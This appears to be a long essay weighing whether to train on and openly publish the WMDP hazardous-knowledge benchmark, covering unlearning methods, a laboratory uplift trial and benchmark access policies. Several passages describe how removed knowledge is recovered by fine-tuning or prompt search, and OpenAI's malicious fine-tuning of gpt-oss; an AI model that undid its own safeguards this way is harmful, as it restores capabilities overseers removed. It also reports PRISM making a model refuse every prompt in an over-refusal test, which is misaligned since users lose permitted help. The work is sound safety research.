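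The inference is weaker for larger models, which generally learn more from each example, and for fine-tuning, since models tend to retain what they see near the end of training. It does not cover question sets with long written solutions, which are more like documents. A large enough collection of solutions to difficult questions could amount to a textbook.

A direct experiment would need to measure hazardous knowledge with questions the model had not trained on or, better, with a practical task. *Deep Ignorance* and Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions, which would not work for a model that had trained on them.

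A side experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that practice with the multiple-choice format can also raise the score, apart from any knowledge or memorisation. The researchers trained two finished models on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice items, after removing any that their word list caught. On the multiple-choice hazard test, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%, a gain of about two points each. A developer who trained on WMDP questions would get this gain as well, and could mistake it for new knowledge of biology.

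In the other experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget corpus to contain false information, then mixed the result into the last stage of a filtered model's training. They expected a model with wrong beliefs about the subject to be harder to teach. The false documents seemed to slow later learning slightly on the multiple-choice test, but on the other evaluations they were more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. If the rewriting worked as intended, the model could not have learned the right answers from these documents. The researchers suspect that exposure to biology vocabulary helped it exploit shortcuts in the tests. A higher score, even on questions the model has never seen, is therefore weak evidence that it has learned something an attacker could use.

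### Knowledge the model already has

A small amount of further training can restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a finished model. The small size of the question set is less reassuring in such cases, because the training only has to restore access to knowledge the model still has.

The concern that training on these questions could release hidden knowledge applies mainly to models that have undergone unlearning or a similar treatment, which may still contain the knowledge in a suppressed form. A model that has never undergone unlearning already gives its best answer to a multiple-choice question unless it refuses, so the training has little hidden knowledge to release. The same is true of a model whose developer filtered the pretraining data, because it learned little of this knowledge.

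Suppose a company uses unlearning on an open-weight model and then fine-tunes it on a large purchased collection of questions and answers. If the collection includes the WMDP questions, the company could accidentally undo part of its safeguard. Such a company has good reason to keep the questions out of its fine-tuning data, even though they would add little to an ordinary model's knowledge.

Many models are trained to withhold some of what they know, and practice at answering questions about pathogens or exploits might also make them more willing to answer harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* offers a partial reason to take this concern seriously. Other researchers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because, unlike scientific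 knowledge, a tendency such as complying with harmful requests does not require precise facts. If so, a dataset too small to teach virology could still affect a model's willingness to discuss it.

The idea that training on hazard questions makes a model more dangerous remains speculative. WMDP questions are multiple choice, so a model that learns to answer them gets no practice in helping someone with a harmful project. Training on written solutions would be closer to such practice, particularly if the solutions came from a model trained never to refuse. A developer could check for the problem by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after training.

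A dataset company that supplies the WMDP questions gives little new help to someone who wants to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because the questions are already public. Accidental damage is a better reason to exclude them than deliberate misuse.

### Does the knowledge help an attacker?

Even a model that had learned new hazardous facts would be more dangerous only if somebody could use them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people in an actual laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by an author at the University of Virginia, calls this trial and another from the same month the most rigorous attempts so far to study the risk empirically.

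The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

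The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the group with language models did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks when Hong and colleagues included every participant.

The trial showed some signs of a benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial to the combined results of all five tasks estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no effect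 and a modest disadvantage.

So few participants finished that the main result is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore cannot rule out a substantial effect on completing the whole sequence, but it is evidence that a novice with a 2025 chatbot could not easily complete it.

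Hong and colleagues chose these language models because they scored well on biology benchmarks, but the models' knowledge did not reliably carry over to lab work. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks written by experts measure what a model can tell someone who knows which questions to ask and can spot a bad answer, and novices may lack both skills.

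The trial compared novices who had language models with novices who had none. Training a model on a few thousand multiple-choice hazard questions is a far smaller change. If all of a model's biological knowledge gives novices only a modest advantage, a small addition to it should give them less. But this applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. Trained biologists might get more out of the same models, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

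Some biosecurity researchers think people take too much comfort from the difficulty of laboratory work. The usual argument is that this work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down and has to be learned through practice. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes, in days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a whole protocol takes weeks to months to learn, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real obstacle, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which large numbers of students learn every year.

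In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) similarly warn that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge can create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the internet group grew cells without instruction or AI help, although Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. Most participants failed the other core tasks within the eight weeks, and the trial does not show how many would have succeeded with more time.

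If the skill barrier is weaker, as SecureBio argues, then missing knowledge accounts for more of what stops an attacker, and a model that supplies it is more worrying. However, Jia and colleagues base their case partly on how widely available the training materials already are, and an attacker who can learn from those has less need of a model. They consider the ability to work out why an experiment has failed to be the truly scarce knowledge, and a multiple-choice question about a published finding is a poor way to teach it. Their article leaves the effect of AI on these barriers to a later article.

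If training on benchmark questions raises a model's score, the model is not necessarily more dangerous, because the score does not directly measure real-world risk. Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, reviews the field in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. He focuses mainly on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk.

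### If models already know the answers

A common reply is that capable models can already answer most of these questions, so training on them cannot add much. This is largely true for biology. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, which, allowing for random guessing, suggests it would know all but about 230 of the 1,273 biology questions. Training on the rest would teach it, at most, a few hundred short facts that are close to the dangerous ones and mostly come from published papers.

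The allowance for guessing may be too small. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. If a model can guess that well when it does not know the answer, a score of 86.4% would mean it does not know about 320 of the answers, and it may have memorised some of the others. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Maverick scored 70.5%. Even assuming random guessing, that score implies it did not know the answers to nearly 800 of the 1,987 questions. The reply is therefore strongest for biology and would need checking before being applied to the whole set.

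The claim that training on these questions makes a model more dangerous is also a claim about *added* risk, meaning the difference between what an attacker could do with the newly trained model and without it. Without it, the attacker would still have other open-weight models, the published papers and the questions themselves. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could answer hazard questions well when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker with the WMDP file could likewise give it to a model without any training, or could read it directly.

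A small or carefully filtered model may know few of the answers, so training on the questions would change it more, but this would matter less to an attacker, who could choose a more capable model. That depends on capable open-weight models with the knowledge remaining available. If their developers began to filter pretraining data routinely, datasets that could restore the removed knowledge would matter more, although document collections would still be a greater concern than short questions.

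The reply may not apply as well to newer benchmarks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. It found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks, which are thought to be more relevant to real-world risks. A capable model has little left to learn from old, easy questions, but it could learn more from difficult practical problems, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, especially if expert solutions are attached. A developer who decides that WMDP questions are harmless as training data would therefore have to assess each harder set separately.

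## What are the good reasons to train on these questions?

Training an ordinary model on WMDP questions probably adds little danger, but it spoils them as a test, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. Wanting a higher score is not a good reason. Safety researchers have better ones for training on hazardous material. They may want to remove knowledge from a model, teach filters and models to recognise harmful requests, or find out how capable an attacker could make a model. They can do most of this work with related documents or practical tasks, and need the benchmark questions only for testing.

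### Removing knowledge from a model

Li and colleagues intended the WMDP questions for research on unlearning, but their own method, RMU, never trains on them, and they made this a rule. A company asked to delete someone's personal data can identify the records to remove, but nobody can list every hazardous fact in biology. An unlearning method therefore has to generalise from a sample of hazardous text to the rest of the subject. If the method trained on the questions, a lower score on them would not show that it had generalised.

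RMU trains on a forget corpus and on ordinary text. It changes the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token. Training tries to reduce a quantity called a loss, and RMU's has two parts. The forget loss is

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous documents

Here *h*(*t*) is the activations at one chosen layer, **u** is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and *c* sets the size of the target. Reducing this loss moves the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless values, usually much larger than normal, so the later layers can no longer process the text properly.

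The forget loss alone could damage the whole model, so RMU adds a retain loss:

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of ordinary text

The original model's activations are *h*₀(*t*), so this loss grows whenever the new model processes ordinary text differently from the original. RMU minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. Li and colleagues set α between 350 and 1,600, depending on the model, and changed parameters in only three layers.

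The biology papers in the forget corpus came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The cybersecurity passages came from a search of the code-hosting site GitHub for text on offensive techniques. A language model rated each of these passages from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and only those that scored at least 9 went into the corpus.

In biology, the rule against using the questions still allows RMU to train on text that contains many of the answers, because the forget corpus includes the questions' source papers. A low score therefore does not show that RMU would also remove hazardous knowledge found only in papers outside the corpus.

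Li and colleagues also collected general biology papers and programming text for the retain loss, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles. If the ordinary text is too similar to the hazardous text, the retain loss can restore the knowledge that the forget loss is removing.

The next table gives their results for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on the current release of the questions. The last five rows are from MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on every row.

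| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% |
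| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

RMU brought the hazard scores close to chance and lowered the MMLU average by only one or two points. Three earlier unlearning methods did worse on both measures when Li and colleagues tried them on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered the biology score most, to 43.8%, also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 for RMU.

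However, the average MMLU score hides large losses in two of the benchmark's 57 subjects. After unlearning, both models did no better than chance on introductory virology, and Yi-34B's advantage over guessing on computer security fell by nearly two thirds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, and they encourage other researchers to try the subject-specific texts that Li's team had set aside.

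They did train on the questions for one purpose, to check whether the unlearned models still held the answers in a hidden form. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and tries to pick the right option, on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions. On the other half, it did only slightly better than guessing. Documents could not have replaced the questions, because a probe needs examples with known answers. Training the probe left the language model unchanged.

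A model may regain hazardous knowledge even after a probe fails to find it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its score on the hazard questions recovered. They used the first release of the questions and the earlier unlearning method. The model may have relearned some of the material from the corpus instead of recovering what it had lost, but an attacker would benefit either way.

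### Unlearning with the questions themselves

Some later work trains on the questions directly. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) present a method called PRISM in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. For their experiments on hazardous knowledge, they built a set of training dialogues whose forget portion contains paraphrased WMDP biology questions and harmful requests from two other collections.

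PRISM first trains a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. It then changes the model so that the probe classifies the model's activations on the forget set as harmless, and the model is less likely to give the responses in that set. To make the result harder to reverse, it trains both the probe and the model against small worst-case disturbances.

Yan and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP. On biology, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 48.9% to 25.1% and Ministral-8B's from 55.2% to 32.3%. These scores are much harder to interpret than RMU's, because a paraphrase tests the same fact as the original. A model trained to fail on a reworded question about chilled dough will probably fail on the original too, and the rest of its baking knowledge may still be intact.

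Yan and colleagues held back some question-and-answer pairs to test the probe. For the language model, they report a single biology score that doesn't separate questions whose paraphrases were in the training data from those whose paraphrases were not. That score shows that training changed how the model answers questions like these, but not how much hazardous biology knowledge it lost beyond them.

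PRISM also badly damaged the models' general performance. Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, barely above chance, and Ministral-8B's fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. A model that can hardly answer any academic multiple-choice questions will do badly on WMDP regardless of which knowledge it has lost. PRISM still came first in the overall ranking, which rescales hazard and general scores between the worst and best methods in the comparison, then combines them. A method can therefore rank first while removing most of a model's measured academic knowledge, if the other methods do worse.

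### What else the model forgets

A method that trains only on documents can also remove legitimate knowledge that a general test barely covers. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured this in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, using harmless questions close to the hazardous ones. They had GPT-5.2 identify 25 topics in each of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sets and write four questions on each topic, making 100 per field. The biology questions cover topics such as how viruses evolve and how doctors diagnose infections. The cybersecurity questions cover how vulnerabilities work and how defenders detect attacks, without giving working exploits.

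Three language models checked the questions for accuracy, difficulty and potential harm. A human expert also checked the cybersecurity questions, but Diamant and colleagues did not have the biology questions checked in the same way because that would have taken too much specialist time.

They tested five unlearning methods on two models. The table shows RMU on Zephyr-7B and ELM on Llama-3-8B. For RMU, they used the unlearned model that its makers had published. ELM makes a model answer more like a novice.

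| Model, method and field | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless nearby questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, biology | 65.9% → 31.7% | 58.7% → 57.6% | 98% → 47% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, cybersecurity | 41.8% → 30.4% | 58.7% → 57.6% | 96% → 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM, biology | 69.1% → 33.2% | 60.1% → 53.9% | 100% → 48% |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM, cybersecurity | 44.4% → 30.2% | 60.1% → 53.9% | 97% → 38% |

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about one point on MMLU and 51 points on the harmless biology questions. Even on a narrower test of school and college biology, the score fell by only three points. Every method that lowered the WMDP biology score below 35% also left the model answering fewer than half of the harmless biology questions correctly.

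The harmless questions are probably easier than intended. Their makers asked GPT-5.2 for doctoral-level questions, but models that scored at most 69% on WMDP got almost all of these right before unlearning. Some answers may also be guessable from the options, as in WMDP. Neither problem explains why the same model gets so many fewer right after unlearning. RMU may have stopped it from processing text that looks hazardous without removing all the facts, but that doesn't help a virologist who needs the answer.

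Diamant and colleagues also tried to recover the removed knowledge, for example by searching for text that would bring out the right answers when added to the prompt. After one removal method, OrthoGrad, this raised Llama-3-8B's biology score from 27.4% to 62.5%, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there. After RMU, the score rose only from 25.0% to 28.1%. But RMU had also reduced the model's MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, and this general damage may partly explain why the biology score recovered so little.

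### Training filters and refusals

A filter for pretraining data has to recognise documents, so it should be trained on documents, as the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier that did well on model-written answers to WMDP questions did poorly on real pretraining text.

Questions are more useful for training a filter for users' requests, but WMDP's are exam questions with four answer options, and people who want help with an attack seldom write in that format. Developers can write more realistic requests on the same topics. They do not need the correct answers for refusal training, because the model learns to decline.

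Training on material like this can make a model too cautious. Llama-2-7B refused 87.8% of prompts in a test for excessive refusals before PRISM and all of them after. Yan and colleagues suggest that part of their method can suppress harmless content close to the forget set. PRISM cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 17.8% to zero, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still worked 19.6% of the time, down from 24.2%.

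Refusal training on the benchmark also makes a low score ambiguous, because the model may still have the knowledge. Li and colleagues ran their probes partly to rule this out.

### Measuring what an attacker could do

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its developer cannot judge the risk of release only by how the model behaves when it is released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible before releasing them. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

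For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model to do them with access to a web browser. In reinforcement learning, a model makes repeated attempts and training favours the successful ones. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

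The trained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the "High" capability level of the company's safety framework in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology evaluations. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

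This test is better evidence about an open-weight model than a WMDP score, because the researchers tried to increase the model's capabilities. It doesn't establish an upper limit on those capabilities. Someone with better data or more time might succeed where OpenAI failed, although few attackers would have its training methods. The finding also applies only to models from August 2025, so developers would need to repeat the test for more capable ones.

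A worst-case test should include whatever an attacker would use, and an attacker can download WMDP, so a developer has a legitimate reason to include its questions in the training for that test. The questions would probably add little to training that rewards the model for succeeding at practical tasks, and a developer who included them would have to measure the result with other tests.

Developers who claim to have removed knowledge from an open-weight model need a similar test, which can take little compute. Yan and colleagues used RMU to remove the text of the Harry Potter books from a model, then trained it on 100 samples of the removed text. After 50 training steps, the model could reproduce almost as much of the text as before unlearning. A model unlearned with PRISM resisted relearning well at that point, but after 100 steps it had regained most of its ability to answer questions about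 the books.

### Do defenders need this knowledge?

One objection to unlearning is that it takes knowledge from defenders as well as attackers. The objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where both sides look for the same weaknesses. Li and colleagues give the example of detecting unusual network activity. A better model of normal activity helps a security team spot an intruder, but it also helps the intruder blend in.

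Of WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 869 cover background knowledge, reviewing program functions, or reading network packets, all of which are part of security analysts' ordinary work. Yi-34B's fall from 84% to 46% in computer security gives some idea of what analysts would lose if models lacked this knowledge.

Li and colleagues think some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attacks. They argue that a model could lose the history of weapons programmes without becoming much less useful for developing countermeasures. This seems plausible in principle, but the virology scores and the harmless questions from Diamant and colleagues show that current methods remove a good deal more than that.

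Li and colleagues propose that companies offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. Each company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do. It would also have to keep control of the original model, so the arrangement does not work for open-weight releases, where everyone gets the same files.

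The defenders' argument is therefore a good reason to leave security knowledge in a model and to teach it more, but a weak reason to train on WMDP. If a few thousand multiple-choice questions contain too little to help an attacker much, they won't help a defender much either. A developer who wants a model to read network packets can train it on new packets, manuals, code and practical exercises, and keep the benchmark for testing.

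### Keeping the test valid

Researchers who need to train on the questions, for example to build a probe, should first divide them into a training part and a test part. Questions from the same paper should go in the same part, since one can reveal the answer to another. Testing on half the questions makes the score only slightly less precise. For a biology score near 60%, the margin of error grows from about 2.7 points to 3.8.

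Unlearning studies also need one group of questions for choosing the method's settings and another for the reported score, even when the method trains only on documents. Diamant and colleagues chose the settings for several methods by looking for the largest fall in the WMDP score with the smallest loss on MMLU, so the settings may work better on those questions than on others.

Anyone who releases a model trained on the questions should list which ones they used, in what form and with what answers. Other people can then leave those questions out when they test the model or one built from it. Without the list, separating the training questions from the test questions keeps only the original experiment's results valid, because the next person to download the model will probably test it on the whole benchmark.

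A model trained for harm should stay inside the organisation that trained it. OpenAI did not release its maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b. If it had, an attacker could have skipped the training that the experiment was meant to simulate.

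## Should the questions be published openly?

Most safety research needs the benchmark questions only for testing, so the makers of a question set have to decide who should be able to run the test. They can publish all the questions, give them only to people who identify themselves and accept terms (gated access), release part of the set, or keep the questions private and publish only scores. Wider release makes errors easier to find, but gives attackers the questions and makes it more likely that models will be trained on them.

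### What outsiders do with an open test

Li and colleagues published WMDP because they thought private tests shut out other researchers, covered too few kinds of misuse and held back work on unlearning.

WMDP has benefited from outside research. A user found the fault in the order of the answer options, people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped remove biology questions that were too harmless, and *Deep Ignorance* showed how often the longest option is the right one. WMDP's own reviewers had missed these problems. A private test can have the same faults, and fewer people can notice them.

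An open test is also easy to repeat. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, includes a ready-made version of *WMDP* that anyone can install. If two groups run the same questions with the same code and get different results, they can look for the cause in the models or their settings.

Most of this requires wide access, but not necessarily open access. Staff at large AI companies and the *Deep Ignorance* researchers would have passed any reasonable screening. A student or an independent researcher might have failed it or never applied.

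The complaint about coverage is weaker, because a private test can be as broad as its makers like. Publication made WMDP narrower, since Li and colleagues left out some areas of biology they considered too sensitive to release openly.

Unlearning research is a better reason to publish. A group working on a new method may test it hundreds of times while adjusting the settings, which would be impractical if another organisation had to run every test. But the group could develop the method on public questions and ask for one final test on private ones, so not every question needs to be public.

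### Can a collection of public facts help an attacker?

An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011. His account includes facts that are already public, because drawing attention to them can also be hazardous.

Li and colleagues accept that a dataset of sensitive information would make attackers more capable, and cite two papers on information hazards in biology, by Lewis and colleagues (2019) and Kevin Esvelt (2018), who also co-wrote the WMDP paper. They chose proxy questions for this reason. The disagreement is over whether a large collection of proxies is still hazardous.

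Someone who wants to cause harm may have all the relevant literature and still not know which parts to read. Publishing benchmark questions about the steps of a dangerous process can show them what to study, even if none of the questions contains the instructions.

WMDP gives readers some guidance about which subjects matter. But most of it would be available even if the questions had stayed private, because the paper describes the threat models and lists the question categories, with the number of questions in each. Someone looking for this guidance would find it faster in the paper than in the 3,668 questions.

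Li and colleagues defend the questions on laboratory methods by saying that they mostly cover knowledge a low-skilled person could easily find online. This shows that the facts are not new, but it doesn't answer the worry about selection. Their position on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, is harder to defend. They believe that wide public access to information about vectors would bring little benefit and could be harmful, yet the first release had 345 questions on vector research, more than a fifth of the biology set. Publishing these questions is consistent with that belief only if a quiz question reveals much less than a model that can explain the subject and answer follow-up questions. That is probably true of most of the questions, but each one has to be judged separately.

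The source papers are under tighter control than the questions. SecureBio gives the biology forget corpus only to people who fill in a form with their names, affiliations and collaborators, and who agree not to share it beyond those collaborators without permission. The papers came from PubMed, a public database, so the restriction mainly protects the selection of papers. The check is light, since applicants without an affiliation can write "N/A" and should expect the files within 24 hours. Collecting names may discourage some people and help to trace a leak, but it won't stop someone who lies on the form.

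Publishing the questions while gating the papers makes sense if more detailed collections are more hazardous. The biology corpus is far longer than the questions written from it and includes the methods that the questions leave out. Short proxy questions carry some risk from selection, but less than the papers do, and much of that risk comes from the published list of topics.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

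A team can publish a private question later but cannot withdraw it once it is public. When WMDP's maintainers cut 489 questions, everyone who had downloaded the first release still had them. Nothing in the stated reasons suggests that those questions were dangerous, but if one had been, the maintainers could have done nothing beyond removing it from the benchmark.

Even careful screening of a large set lets some mistakes through. At a hypothetical error rate of one wrongly approved question in a thousand, a set of 3,668 would contain an average of between three and four questions that should have stayed private, and the chance of at least one would be about 97%. A much lower rate would still leave a real chance of a mistake. A fact that was harmless when the experts reviewed it could also become more useful to an attacker as technology changes.

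The harm from publishing a question wrongly judged safe depends on how much it contains. A multiple-choice question reveals a short fact, whereas an expert solution could reveal how to get past an obstacle in the laboratory. The permanence of publication is therefore a modest objection to releasing sets like WMDP and a serious one to releasing sets with detailed answers. The objection also matters more before a set is released. WMDP has been public since March 2024, and taking it down now would inconvenience researchers more than attackers.

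Public questions also end up in training data, which makes the test less reliable. Screening out hazardous questions does not prevent this, because it applies just as much to harmless ones. Keeping the questions private helps only partly, because a tester who runs them on a company's model over the internet sends the text to that company, which could keep it.

### One publisher is enough

Suppose twenty teams each hold the same sensitive material, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the other teams' caution cannot prevent it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and the usual advice is that a team should hesitate to publish if others with the same information have decided against it.

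In WMDP's screening, a single expert's objection was enough to remove a question. No similar rule applies between organisations, so any company can write its own hazard questions and sell or publish them, even if the WMDP team objects.

Scientific publishing has some outside checks. In a discussion summarised by the US National Academies, a speaker named Gitter said that journals screen manuscripts and send them to reviewers before publication, while preprint services screen them and release them immediately. A dataset company can upload a file of questions with no outside review. Another speaker, Diggans, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) offers guidelines for disclosure decisions, but it is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

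The same arithmetic is a problem for gated access. If 200 approved users each have a 1% chance of leaking a set, by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. Restricting access to a large group of approved users therefore delays publication more than it prevents it. A delay may be enough for proxy questions, which do little harm if they leak and stay useful as a test until then, but questions that would seriously help an attacker should stay with very few people or never be written down.

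### What four teams released

Later benchmarks have moved away from WMDP's approach. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Meta classes as private, covers practical laboratory problems. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) measures how much restricted biomedical detail AI systems reveal when users press for it. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) announces a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, which helped make WMDP. Scale developed it under an agreement with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body.

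| Benchmark | Size | What its makers or users have published | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3,668 questions and 122 withheld | All 3,668 questions, with code | Results on the withheld questions |
| VCT | 279 questions | Scores that developers report | The questions and answers |
| BioDisclose | 480 prompts | Sanitised descriptions, grading rules and results | Results on the original wording |
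| DualChem | 600 questions | A summary of the method and results | The questions and answers |

Even WMDP is not completely open, because Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions. Outsiders can check the quality of the public questions and repeat almost all of the experiments, but they have to trust Li and colleagues about the withheld ones. They cannot directly check the benchmark's central assumption that the public questions are good proxies for more dangerous knowledge, because that claim depends on the withheld questions.

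The size given for VCT comes from Reflection, which tested its Beam model only on the 107 questions that do not require images. Reflection reports that Beam was among the best models on these questions and warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. With 107 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points. Since outsiders can't run the test, they depend on each developer to say which questions it used. Reflection says VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so secrecy probably does more to keep the test valid than to keep dangerous facts from attackers.

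BioDisclose needs more secrecy because its prompts ask for open-ended help with restricted work. Zhu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of 24 scenarios. In public descriptions, they replace restricted organisms, materials and quantities with placeholders. For example, a prompt about honey cake might become "How long should a baker heat [ingredient] at [temperature]?" A reader can see what kind of help the prompt asks for and judge whether the grading is sensible, but cannot tell whether the placeholder replaced the secret ingredient or an ordinary one such as salt.

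Fixed rules sort the answers into four levels, from a refusal to a complete procedure, and two people independently graded a sample as a check. The share of answers with detailed technical content ranged from 9.2% to 64.0% across five AI systems. The sanitised version lets outsiders examine the method but not confirm these numbers. They could fill in the blanks and run a similar test, but a different result might come from the new wording. Anyone with enough expertise to fill in the blanks correctly also needs the original less.

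Outsiders have less information for judging DualChem. Sehwag reports that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and that the best model answered about 67% correctly. Government specialists advised on the scope and the types of question, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed the questions. She does not say whether other researchers can obtain the questions. The government's involvement makes it more likely that the benchmark covers relevant subjects, but it doesn't mean that anyone independent has checked the scores.

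One of DualChem's results shows why access to the questions matters. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with help from a language model. The average model scores close to 48% alone, so participants may simply have copied its answers. Or they may have combined the model's knowledge with their own, which would be better evidence of how much a model could help an attacker with some training. An outside researcher would need at least the questions and the participants' individual answers to investigate which happened.

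### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

Biologists are having a similar argument about data. In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments control access to a narrow range of new pathogen data. Several of them also worked on a more detailed version, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. It sorts data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them.

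| Level | Type of data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
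| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants with enhanced traits, in virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before anything leaves. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

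According to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers supported data controls against harmful uses of AI at a 2025 conference. The conference marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that each of the 2025 conference's 27 recommendations needed the endorsement of at least 10% of those attending. The researchers' support is sometimes described as backing for this proposal, but it is evidence of interest in data controls generally, not of agreement on these five levels.

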